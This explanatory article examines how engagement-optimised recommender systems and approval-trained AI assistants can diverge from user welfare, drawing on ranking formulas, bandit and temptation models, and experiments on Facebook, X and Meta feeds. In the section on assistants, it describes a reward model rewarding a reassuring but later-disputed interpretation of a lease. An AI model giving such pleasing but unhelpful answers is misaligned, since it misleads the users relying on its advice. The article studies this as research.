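# How platform operators' incentives diverge from user welfare in recommendation systems and AI assistants

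## What do operators, users and learning systems each optimise?

A recommender system predicts what each user will do and uses those predictions to select and rank items, such as the posts in a social feed, the products in an online shop or the videos that play next. An assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational AI system that answers, advises or acts for a user. Both learn from the people who use them, and a company, called the operator, chooses what they learn to do. The operator earns money from advertising, commissions, subscriptions or sales of its own goods, and what earns it the most may not serve its users best.

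User welfare here means how well the system serves a user's interests as the user would judge them on reflection. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023), a theoretical paper on feed ranking, defines an item's value to the user in nearly the same way and contrasts it with an "immediate, automatic preference". Someone who watches short videos until two in the morning and later regrets it has followed the automatic preference.

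### How a recommender system builds a feed

No system can examine every post on a large platform each time somebody opens the app. It therefore starts by gathering candidates, a few hundred or thousand items that look promising on a cheap first pass. A trained model then predicts, for each candidate, how likely this user is to click on it, like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The system combines those predictions into one score:

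$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{k} w_k\,p_k(u,i)$$

Here $p_k(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that user $u$ will respond to item $i$ with behaviour $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight on that behaviour. The system sorts the candidates by score, shows the top ones and logs what the user does. The log becomes training data for the next version of the model.

The probabilities come from data, but people set the weights, and much of the operator's choice lies in setting them. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the same account of ranking and adds that operators often mix in other signals, such as the credibility of a source or the variety of a playlist. Ranking by the chance of a click or a share is called optimising for engagement, where engagement means measured use, such as clicks, watch time, replies, session length and return visits.

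Outsiders rarely see the weights, but on 13 August 2026 the social network X published those it uses for its default feed, For You, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, by an unnamed blogger who read the code with the help of AI, follows one request through the system, which gathers a few thousand posts, makes about sixty predictions for each, keeps 50 and shows 35. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234.

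A hypothetical example shows the effect of such weights. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying to it, a 0.1% chance of copying its link and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. On those four behaviours, the post scores 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.023, or about 0.10. For a more provocative post, the chances are 4% for a like, 4% for a reply, 0.1% for copying the link and 0.03% for a report. That post scores 0.02 + 0.20 + 0.02 − 0.07, or 0.17, so it ranks higher in the feed, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and three times as likely to report it.

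The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, so a single report does not cancel 468 likes. According to comments in the code, they also compensate for how rare an action is. The system then adjusts the sum further. For instance, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75%. The numbers also change over time. X, then still Twitter, released an earlier formula in 2023 and had already changed the file once by the time the Knight Institute published *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, so the August 2026 weights should be taken as describing the formula at that date.

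### Bandits and A/B tests

The log records how users responded to the items they saw, but not how they might have responded to others. A system that shows only the items it currently ranks highest can therefore miss better ones indefinitely.

A café has the same problem on a small scale. With each coffee, the barista suggests one of three pastries and finds out only whether the customer buys it. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the one-armed bandit, an old nickname for the slot machine. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and learns only from that option's result. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) treats bandits as a general framework for making decisions over time under uncertainty. Suggesting the new cardamom bun to find out how it sells is called exploration, while suggesting the croissant because it has sold best so far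 is called exploitation, a technical term that implies no harm to anyone.

Regret is the reward the algorithm loses by not always having picked the best option. If $\mu_a$ is the average reward from option $a$, $\mu^*$ the average from the best option and $a_t$ the option picked in round $t$, then regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}$$

Say customers accept the croissant 30% of the time, the bun 40% and the muffin 20%. Over 100 coffees, the barista suggests the croissant 60 times and the others 20 times each, and can expect to sell 18 + 8 + 4 = 30 pastries. Suggesting the bun every time would have sold 40, so the regret is 10 pastries. Regret is measured in whatever reward the operator gave the algorithm, so a barista who always suggests the bun has zero regret even if most people who buy it wish they hadn't.

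The café could also run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. It would print two menus, toss a coin to decide which one each customer gets, and compare the takings from each after two weeks. In the simplest design, the split stays the same until the end, whereas a bandit shifts towards whichever option is doing better as results come in.

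Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz write in *Recommender Ecosystems* that recommender systems routinely explore by showing a user something other than the predicted best item. The benefit may come mainly from what the system learns about other people, in which case one user gets a worse recommendation so that others can get better ones. X's feed has a modest version of this, which can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. The code also contains a bandit algorithm for choosing that post, but X leaves it off by default.

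### How an assistant learns from approval

An assistant starts out as a language model, which has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. Prediction makes it fluent without making it useful, so the operator collects judgements. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, or users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. From these judgements the operator trains a reward model, a separate model that takes a request $x$ and an answer $y$ and produces a score $r(x,y)$, a prediction of approval. In a standard formulation, the chance that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends on the gap between their scores:

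$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance of being preferred. The assistant then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually stops the assistant from drifting too far from its starting behaviour. Developers also train assistants on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, but a program can't check most advice this way.

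The reward model plays the same role as the weighted sum in a feed and has the same weakness. Users approve of an answer when they read it, but the benefit may come much later or never. For example, a user may give a thumbs-up to a reassuring interpretation of a lease months before the landlord disputes it. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, observe that the wish to improve people's welfare motivates work on tuning language models to human preferences, but most of this work maximises a single reward number without explicitly building in welfare.

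### Profit, proxy and welfare

The café's profit is its takings minus its costs, over years. The barista's running count of accepted suggestions is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system maximises in place of what is wanted. The customers' welfare is how much better or worse off the pastry left them, all things considered. These three can diverge in different places, and the right fix depends on where they diverge.

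Profit and welfare diverge when the operator does better by serving the user worse. A scoring rule from Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, makes this easy to see. Let $v$ be the platform's estimate of what an offer is worth to the user and $p$ its price, and rank offers by

$$s = v-\alpha p$$

The ranking follows consumer surplus, which is what the user gains after paying, when α = 1, and ignores price when α = 0. Suppose one pair of headphones is worth $100 to the user and priced at $80, and another is worth $90 and priced at $50. The user gains $20 from the first and $40 from the second, so α = 1 ranks the cheaper pair first and α = 0 ranks the more expensive pair first. A shop that takes a 10% commission earns $8 on the more expensive pair and $5 on the cheaper one, so it prefers α = 0. The shop has a conflict of interest, because it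 knows the cheaper pair is the better deal for the user but makes more money by showing the other.

Franck and Peitz also relate α to λ, the weight a ranking gives to buyers' gains relative to sellers'. If the offers cost the same to supply, α = 2 − 1/λ. Full weight on buyers (λ = 1) gives α = 1, and equal weights (λ = 1/2) give α = 0. By the same formula, α is negative when λ is below one half, so a higher price moves an offer up the list.

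Measurement error can make a proxy diverge from user welfare even when the operator and its users want the same thing. A public library that wants to recommend books its readers will be glad to have read cannot observe gladness, so it counts loans and ends up promoting books that people borrow and abandon. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) lists some of the ways this happens online: a user may reply to a post out of anger, click only to find out what an item is, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. Sometimes the system cannot observe the outcome that matters at all. Boutilier and colleagues note that a shop records the sale of a camera but not how well the camera serves its owner over the following years.

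They also show how a system can estimate each user's tastes perfectly and still fail users as a group. In their example, five users are closer in taste to one creator and three to another, and a creator with an audience below four quits. Matching every user to the nearest creator drives the second creator away and leaves three users with content that suits them less. Sending the second creator one more user, with almost no preference between the two, would have kept both. The score measured how well an item suited one user at the time, but not how the match would affect the content available later.

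To tell which gap is at work in a given case, one can ask what would happen if the operator could read every user's considered judgement. That knowledge would solve the library's problem but wouldn't change how the headphone shop behaves.

So measurement error calls for better measurement, such as surveys, longer follow-up or users' own words. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues argue that clicks and ratings record what a user chose but not why. They gave a language model people's past reviews and descriptions of the items from six Amazon and Goodreads datasets. With no further training, it did about as well as a conventional recommender trained on around a million interactions. That is a striking result, but the study tested how well the model predicted people's choices, which doesn't show whether they were glad of them.

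Resolving a conflict of interest requires changing what is profitable for the operator, through different fees, real competition or legal duties. Better measurement alone may make the conflict worse, since a shop that knows exactly how much a customer values a pair of headphones is well placed to charge that much. In practice, conflicts of interest and bad proxies reinforce each other, because an operator that profits from an error has little reason to look for it. If a bad proxy also hurts profit, for example when clickbait drives subscribers away, the operator has a strong reason to fix it without outside pressure.

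### Sixteen objectives for a recommendation

*Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) classifies what operators pursue more finely than the word "profit" does. It starts from a benchmark of independent advice, roughly what an adviser with no stake in the outcome would recommend, and sets out fifteen other objectives that can lead a platform to depart from it. It then applies this classification to the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's rules for the largest platforms. The examples in the table are illustrations.

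| Group | Objectives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Independent advice | A shop lists first the headphones that suit the buyer best, whatever it earns on them |
| Immediate value capture | Third-party transaction monetisation; own-offer monetisation; end-user surplus extraction; sponsored recommendation; advertising inventory generation; preference learning | A marketplace ranks its own batteries above an equivalent, cheaper brand |
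| Future value creation | Engagement and retention; perception shaping; operational demand steering; ecosystem dependence; preserving the gateway | A booking site demotes a hotel that offers lower prices on its own website |
| Influence, welfare and integrity | Third-party persuasion; ideological and social influence; welfare and public interest; platform integrity and safety | A feed withholds suspected spam from people who do not follow its author |

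A platform can depart from independent advice without harming users. Few users would object to it withholding spam, for example. Preference learning, the objective behind exploration, is listed as a form of immediate value capture because the platform collects information about users by choosing what to show them. Measurement error is rightly absent from the list because it isn't an objective. A platform can sincerely aim to give independent advice and still fail.

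The classification can be hard to apply. A marketplace that puts its own batteries first may be favouring itself, or the batteries may be the best buy. In their companion paper, Franck and Peitz warn that the cause of a ranking difference cannot be inferred from the difference alone. They add that whether users lose or gain can depend on what is being compared. If a platform starts to give price more weight and prices stay fixed, some users get a cheaper product that they like less than the one they would have seen before. If sellers then cut prices to rank higher, the same users may be better off.

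### Where the interests of operator and user coincide

Operators' and users' interests align in much of what these systems do. Good matches save users time and bring operators sales. Selecting and ordering products is part of the service, and Franck and Peitz reject the unfiltered list as a standard of comparison because nobody wants to read a catalogue of millions of products in random order. Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Recommender systems and competitive harm*, cite work by Donnelly and colleagues in which some personalisation left all parties better off than a plain best-seller list did.

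Repeat business also gives operators a reason to serve users well. A subscriber who enjoyed last month's films renews, and an adviser who gives bad advice loses people's trust and then their business. An operator that expects to be around for years should therefore give up some quick gains to protect its reputation. How much it should give up depends on whether users can tell that the advice was bad. A diner knows within the hour whether a restaurant was good, but someone who took advice on a pension may need thirty years to find out, and even then will not know how the alternatives would have done.

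Wang (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, models software agents that compare recommendations from rival platforms on behalf of users. The platforms can exaggerate, and each agent judges a platform's credibility only from items its user has consumed. In this model, access to more platforms does not necessarily make users better off, because exaggeration and agents' limited ability to check it can cancel the benefits of competition. Under some conditions, however, tracking credibility guarantees users a better average outcome than staying with their original platform.

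## Why can maximising engagement leave users worse off?

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models an operator that wants only to make its users as well off as possible, and finds that it can still harm them. The operator sees what people do but has to guess what they want. The paper compares it to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of crisps that a guest has emptied. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves crisps or can't stop eating them and hopes that somebody will move the bowl.

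### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two decision-makers. The impulsive one, "system 1", reacts to whatever is on the screen. If an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. The reflective one, "system 2", thinks ahead. It decides whether to open the app, and during a session it can decide to leave only after an item that had no impulsive appeal. They count system 2's interests as the user's real interests, so utility in their model corresponds to user welfare.

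A session depends on three properties of the content. Its value, $\bar v$, is the average benefit of an item while the user still has some use for the feed. Its span, $q$, is the probability, after each item, that the user has a use for another. Its moreishness, $p$, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which makes the user continue to the next one. The model also includes $W$, the value of what the user could otherwise have done in the time one item takes.

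A session then has two phases. In the first, the user gains $\bar v-W$ per item on average, and this lasts for an average of $1/(1-q)$ items. In the second, the user has had enough but keeps going for as long as each item appeals to the impulsive self. That adds $p/(1-p)$ items on average, which bring no benefit and cost $W$ each. For a user who opens the app, the expected session length $T$ and utility $S$ are therefore

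$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the expected utility is negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user stays away, so both quantities are zero. The operator observes $T$ but not $S$. This hardly matters if nothing is moreish ($p=0$) and all content has the same value, because anything that lengthens sessions then also raises utility. When $p$ is above zero, a longer session may mean that the feed stayed useful for longer or that the user found it harder to leave.

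### How an A/B test can pick the worse design

Suppose each item lasts a minute, $\bar v=1.5$ and $W=0.5$, so a useful minute is worth +1 to the user and a wasted one −0.5. Design A of a video app averages 10 useful minutes and 2 wasted ones per session, while design B averages 8 useful and 16 wasted. A session on A lasts 12 minutes and is worth 10 − 1 = 9 to the user. A session on B lasts 24 minutes and is worth 8 − 8 = 0. An operator that runs an A/B test and keeps the design people spend more time on will choose B, and may sincerely believe that it has made the app twice as good.

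Users of B are also close to leaving. The table shows what happens if an operator starts with 10 useful minutes and no wasted minutes, then makes the content steadily more moreish.

| Wasted minutes | Moreishness ($p$) | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 12 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 30 | 0 |
| 21 | 0.955 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, time spent rises with moreishness until the user quits altogether, or goes "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises session length leaves the user with exactly zero utility. An operator tracking time spent would see only improvement up to that point.

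In practice, users would leave more gradually, because they value their time differently. Someone with $W=0.75$ gains only 0.75 from a useful minute and loses 0.75 from a wasted one, so they leave once the wasted minutes exceed 10. People with the best alternatives leave first, while sessions get longer among those who remain. An operator that looks only at average time per active user will miss these departures, but one that also counts its users might notice them.

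### When engagement and welfare rise together

Longer sessions can also leave users better off. Suppose the operator of design A buys better videos, and the resulting design C gives 15 useful minutes and 4 wasted ones. Sessions grow from 12 minutes to 19, and welfare from 9 to 13. C would rightly beat A in an A/B test on time spent, but B would still beat C.

Moreishness can also come with quality, since a gripping story is often a good one. Suppose value rises with moreishness, with $\bar v=1.5+0.8p$, and span stays at 0.9. As the content becomes more moreish, welfare rises from 10 to 14.5 while sessions grow from 10 minutes to 13. Welfare then declines, reaching zero when sessions last about 46 minutes. An operator that keeps making content more moreish therefore increases time spent throughout, but first helps its users and then harms them.

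Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available, it must be more moreish, have a longer span and a lower value, or both. The second case can occur even when users have no impulsive self. A five-minute repair video worth +1 a minute leaves the viewer 5 points better off. A twenty-minute version worth +0.2 a minute holds them four times as long but leaves them only 4 points better off. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives a similar example for chatbots that charge by use, in which a student may benefit from a long conversation but an engineer who needs a quick answer does not.

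Conversely, if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare. The potential for harm therefore depends on the content available to the operator, which the model takes as given.

### Enrichment and temptation

Kleinberg and colleagues' basic model is about when people stop. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, look instead at what people pick, which suits Netflix or YouTube better than a feed where seeing a post is already consuming it. Each option has some enrichment $e$, the benefit the user really wants, and some temptation $t$, its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest score

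$$\lambda e+(1-\lambda)t$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives to enrichment at the moment of choice. The options always include something outside the platform. Here is a hypothetical evening for a user with $\lambda=0.25$:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long documentary | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Popular science video | 7 | 6 | 6.25 |
| Reality show | 3 | 8 | 6.75 |
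| Online gambling, on another site | 0 | 8 | 6 |

If the service recommends only the documentary, the user gambles instead and gets no enrichment. If it recommends only the science video, the user watches it and gets an enrichment of 7. Adding the reality show cuts that to 3. In standard models an extra recommendation does no harm because the user can ignore it, but here the user may choose it over something better. If the alternative were revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 12 and a temptation of 1, the user would watch any of the three programmes instead of revising, so recommending nothing would be best for the user.

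Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is to recommend, in each round, the item that yields the most expected enrichment, including any the user gets elsewhere after turning it down. The proof assumes that the system knows everything except which outside option the user has at that moment. To estimate enrichment and temptation from data, they assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, ranking by clicks beat ranking by enrichment alone when the outside options were more tempting and less enriching, because it kept people away from something worse.

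They also tested the policy on MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. MovieLens doesn't record which recommendations people passed over, so they simulated those choices using the dates of the ratings. They also assumed that ratings reflect enrichment alone. Over 50 rounds of simulated viewing, their policy produced more enrichment than ranking by ratings or by clicks, though they show the margin only in a chart. This is weak evidence about real viewers, because the simulated viewers chose exactly as the model assumes and the policy was given the model's estimates as perfect information. Under those conditions, the theorem nearly guaranteed that the policy would do best.

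### Can more behavioural data close the gap?

Operators have far more data than session lengths, but Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that even a large amount of it will not reveal what users really want. On this view, what people do is a biased proxy for what they want, because quick reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. Collecting more data makes predictions of behaviour more accurate without removing the bias. Lerman's argument is conceptual and includes no experiment, but it can be tested mathematically.

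Two designs can have exactly the same distribution of session lengths but differ in their value to users. A design D with 17 useful minutes and 7 wasted ones would have sessions averaging 24 minutes, just like design B, but they would be worth 13.5 to the user instead of 0. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a session is the sum of two random waiting times, one governed by $q$ and the other by $p$. D swaps the two values, which leaves the distribution of the sum unchanged, so B and D cannot be distinguished by timing sessions, however many are timed.

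Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants. They treat behaviour as the product of a person's wants and the way that person turns wants into actions, biases included. Neither can be observed directly, and any set of wants can explain any behaviour if paired with a suitable way of acting on them. Someone who scrolls until two in the morning may want to scroll and be perfectly rational, or may want to sleep and lack self-control. They might even want the opposite of everything they do and be consistently terrible at getting it. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler. To choose between them, an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which no amount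 of observed behaviour can supply.

With such an assumption, however, behaviour can reveal a good deal. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper by researchers at Meta, use the times at which people come back. They assume that each visit makes another one more likely in two ways, through an impulsive pull that fades quickly and through usefulness, whose effect lasts longer. The rate at which a user returns at time $t$ is

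$$r(t)=\mu+\sum_{s<t}\left[a_s\beta_1e^{-\beta_1(t-s)}+b_s\beta_2e^{-\beta_2(t-s)}\right],\qquad \beta_1>\beta_2$$

where $\mu$ is a base rate, $a_s$ measures the impulsive appeal of the visit at time $s$ and $b_s$ measures its usefulness. In their main simulations $\beta_1=4$ and $\beta_2=1$, so after one unit of time the impulsive pull is down to 2% of its initial strength and the useful one to 37%. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough return times pin down both components. On synthetic data their method recovered the components, and ranking by estimated usefulness served the simulated users much better than ranking by engagement.

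The mathematics only separates a fast component from a slow one. Treating the slow one as usefulness is an assumption, the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say has to come from outside the data. It is plausible for clickbait but wrong for a gambler who has been coming back for twenty years, and Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model. Their proof also requires that what a user sees does not depend on when that user visited before, and a feed that updates after every visit would probably break this condition.

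Lerman's claim therefore holds for more data of the same kind, but is too strong if it covers all behaviour. Return visits, for example, can distinguish B from D, because the person with $W=0.75$ would abandon B and keep using D. Lerman also cites work by Agarwal and colleagues as an attempt to separate the two signals, and calls for asking users directly about their considered preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small survey could show an operator whether engagement and satisfaction move together on its platform, and therefore how far to trust its much larger behavioural dataset.

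### The revealed-preference objection

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. A defender of engagement ranking can use it to dispute every example above. Users open the app freely and can easily close it, so the defender can ask what entitles an outsider to call 16 of their minutes wasted. If subscribers tell a streaming service that they want documentaries, then cancel when it offers them, their cancellations look like better evidence of what they want than their words.

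Operators can also cite experiments. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently have substantially higher long-run retention than users with chronological feeds. If ranking by engagement made people worse off, we would expect them to gradually leave.

This is meaningful evidence that many people prefer a ranked feed to an unranked one, but it doesn't show that they have the best feed the operator could offer. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users keep coming as long as the app leaves them no worse off than staying away, so they return to both A and B. Retention is even less informative when use is compulsive. *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who combine habit with planning. When the recommender maximised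 engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly became addicted, while those for whom most of it was harmless gradually left. The users who stayed were the ones doing badly, so although the simulation is simplified, it shows why an operator can't assume that loyal users are content.

More fundamentally, the economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that choices alone do not reveal preferences, and that learning what people prefer also requires introspection and discussion. *Recommended Selves* (2026) extends this argument to recommender systems that rely only on behavioural signals.

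People's choices also conflict. Someone who scrolls at midnight may set a time limit the next morning or delete the account a month later. Anyone who relies on revealed preference has to explain why the choice to scroll should count for more than these later choices. Kleinberg and colleagues propose using such conflicts as evidence. If more users voluntarily switch on break reminders as engagement rises, the extra engagement is probably making them worse off. This evidence comes from users' own requests for help, which answers the objection that such judgements impose an outsider's taste.

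Anwar and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by saying that every recommender must serve one of the user's two selves. They suggest letting people choose at the start between a system based on engagement and one based on enrichment, and predict that users would always choose enrichment. This prediction follows only because they assume the reflective self makes the choice. Real people might decline the enrichment system, some for good reasons, such as enjoying unplanned fun or distrusting a company's idea of what enriches them.

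In Shirali's model, users can train the feed by ignoring what they don't want, but only those who look far enough ahead find this worthwhile. Suppose tempting videos hold a user for 20 minutes and useful ones for 10, and the system maximises time. The user has to turn down more than half of the tempting videos, and give up any enjoyment they would have brought, before showing useful ones yields more viewing time. Other users keep getting tempting videos, and their clicks then look like a preference for them. A small extra signal, such as a button that takes a moment's effort to press, greatly reduces the foresight required.

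Asking people what they want also has problems. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the news interests that 698 users had stated with the articles they clicked on. For 77% of users, the category they clicked most was one they had named. But on average, only about 23% of the categories that a user either named or clicked on were both named and clicked. The clicks outside users' stated interests could reflect temptation or interests they hadn't thought to mention.

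## What do experiments on feeds show about user welfare?

Experiments can test whether engagement and welfare diverge on real platforms, but different experiments change very different things. Paying people to leave Facebook removes the ranking, the adverts, friends' photographs and a lot of screen time all at once. If those people then feel better, the ranking may have had little to do with it. Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first, changes the ranking and leaves most of the rest in place.

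### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested the ranking by itself on Twitter, now X. Users there could choose between a feed ranked by predicted engagement and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets of their ranked feed before they could read them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the chronological feed, then showed each person both sets in random order. For every tweet, users reported how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

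The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary. An effect of 0.06 SD would raise a tweet from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, and an effect of 0.47 SD would raise it to the 68th.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the user sees in the tweet | +0.47 | +0.75 |
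| Anger the user feels | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. The ranked feed contained more hostility towards the other party (0.24 SD) and made readers feel worse about that party (0.17 SD). Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, since a company that tests its feed for retention should want users to enjoy themselves. Readers reported more happiness (0.12 SD), but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

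Twitter's internal A/B tests, which Milli and colleagues cite, had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. A company that looked only at time spent would therefore consider the ranked feed a success, even though users only slightly preferred it and disliked the political posts it chose. This is a mild form of the pattern that Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts when content is moreish. The audit does not support the idea that users would be happier with no ranking.

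Milli and colleagues also compared the engagement feed with one built from users' own answers, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the twenty or so they had rated. Users were bound to rate this feed higher, so its content is the more interesting result. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier. But it was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and it contained about as much hostility towards that side as the engagement feed did. Some users seem to want to read attacks on their opponents even when asked to think about what they want to see.

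The audit is a snapshot of ten tweets per feed, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm had also partly shaped the chronological feed, because people had found some of the accounts they followed through its recommendations. A rating given just after reading a tweet is different from a judgement about whether an evening on Twitter was well spent.

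### Paying people to leave

Economists have measured how social media affects people's lives by paying users to stop using it. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. About 61% named a sum below $102, and the researchers paid a randomly chosen group of them to deactivate. Those users spent less time online, spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and knew less about the news. Their subjective wellbeing, an index of survey answers on topics such as happiness and anxiety, rose by about 0.09 standard deviations.

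*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow, Wittenbrink and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger deactivation experiments, run before the 2020 election with about 35,000 people in total. In each, one group deactivated for six weeks and the comparison group for only the first week. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. In exploratory analysis, people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect.

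These average effects are small. An improvement of 0.06 SD would move someone in the middle of the distribution up by about two percentiles. The average would also be 0.06 SD if one user in ten gained 0.6 SD, a large improvement, and the other nine gained nothing. The differences by age and sex suggest that the effect varies, but exploratory subgroup findings often fail to replicate.

Participants know they have left Facebook, so some of the reported improvement could come from expecting to feel better. The weeks before an American election may also be an unusually unpleasant time to be on social media. Leaving while friends remain is different from everybody leaving, because friends are one reason people stay.

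Many users value Facebook. In the 2018 experiment, 39% of recruits wanted at least $102 to give it up for four weeks. The experiment left them out, so its results describe the people who were least attached. Someone might reasonably accept slightly lower spirits in return for news and contact with friends. But after a month away, participants asked for less money to leave again, and they continued to use Facebook less. So at least part of the value people first placed on Facebook probably reflected habit, or a poor guess about life without it.

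### How much use comes from poor self-control?

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested more directly whether people's impulsive use differs from what they would choose on reflection, with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. It remained lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that social media use is habit-forming.

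Other participants could set limits on their own future screen time, and these limits substantially reduced their use even though they weren't paid to set them. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend looking for this kind of voluntary request for help. Participants also said they were less likely to lose sleep or use their phones to procrastinate, according to *Hooked on your smartphone?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR).

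Allcott and colleagues used these responses and a model of habit and temptation to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief of the same name, puts the figure at about a third. The evidence that people want to use their phones less is strong, because participants acted on that wish. The 31% figure is less certain because it depends on how much these people would use social media with perfect self-control, which nobody observed and which had to be estimated with the model. It is also an estimate for social media as a whole, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the ranking from other temptations to pick up a phone, such as notifications, messages from friends and boredom.

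### What happens without the ranking?

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved consenting users from the default feeds to chronological ones. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms. Over three months, the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or other key political attitudes.

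Political attitudes do not measure whether users were better off. A feed can waste someone's evening without changing their opinion of Republicans, so these results don't show that ranking is harmless. The drop in time spent doesn't show whether users were better off either, because the lost minutes could have been useful, wasted or some of each.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured both engagement and subjective wellbeing. In summer 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to keep either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching users from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised their engagement by 0.14 SD. The opposite switch lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, though this fell just short of statistical significance. Neither switch significantly affected subjective wellbeing.

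This experiment is the most direct test of whether an engagement-ranked feed affects how people feel about their lives, and it detected no effect. That makes a large average effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. For the larger group, those who started on the algorithmic feed, the margin of error on engagement was about ±0.065 SD. If the wellbeing estimate was about as precise, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as that of leaving Facebook altogether.

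Gauthier and colleagues also found that new users of the algorithmic feed moved 0.12 SD towards more conservative positions on policy and current events, but people who left it did not move back. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them in the chronological feed. An experiment that only removes the ranking, as Meta's did, can therefore miss effects that the ranking has already had. It is unknown whether effects on welfare also persist in this way.

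*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the most drastic test, run in India with a video platform similar to TikTok. It compared 2 million users who received randomly chosen posts with 6 million who kept the personalised feed. Over a month, time on the platform fell by 35% in the group that received random posts, and average exposure to toxic posts, defined here as abusive political content aimed at minorities, fell by 27%.

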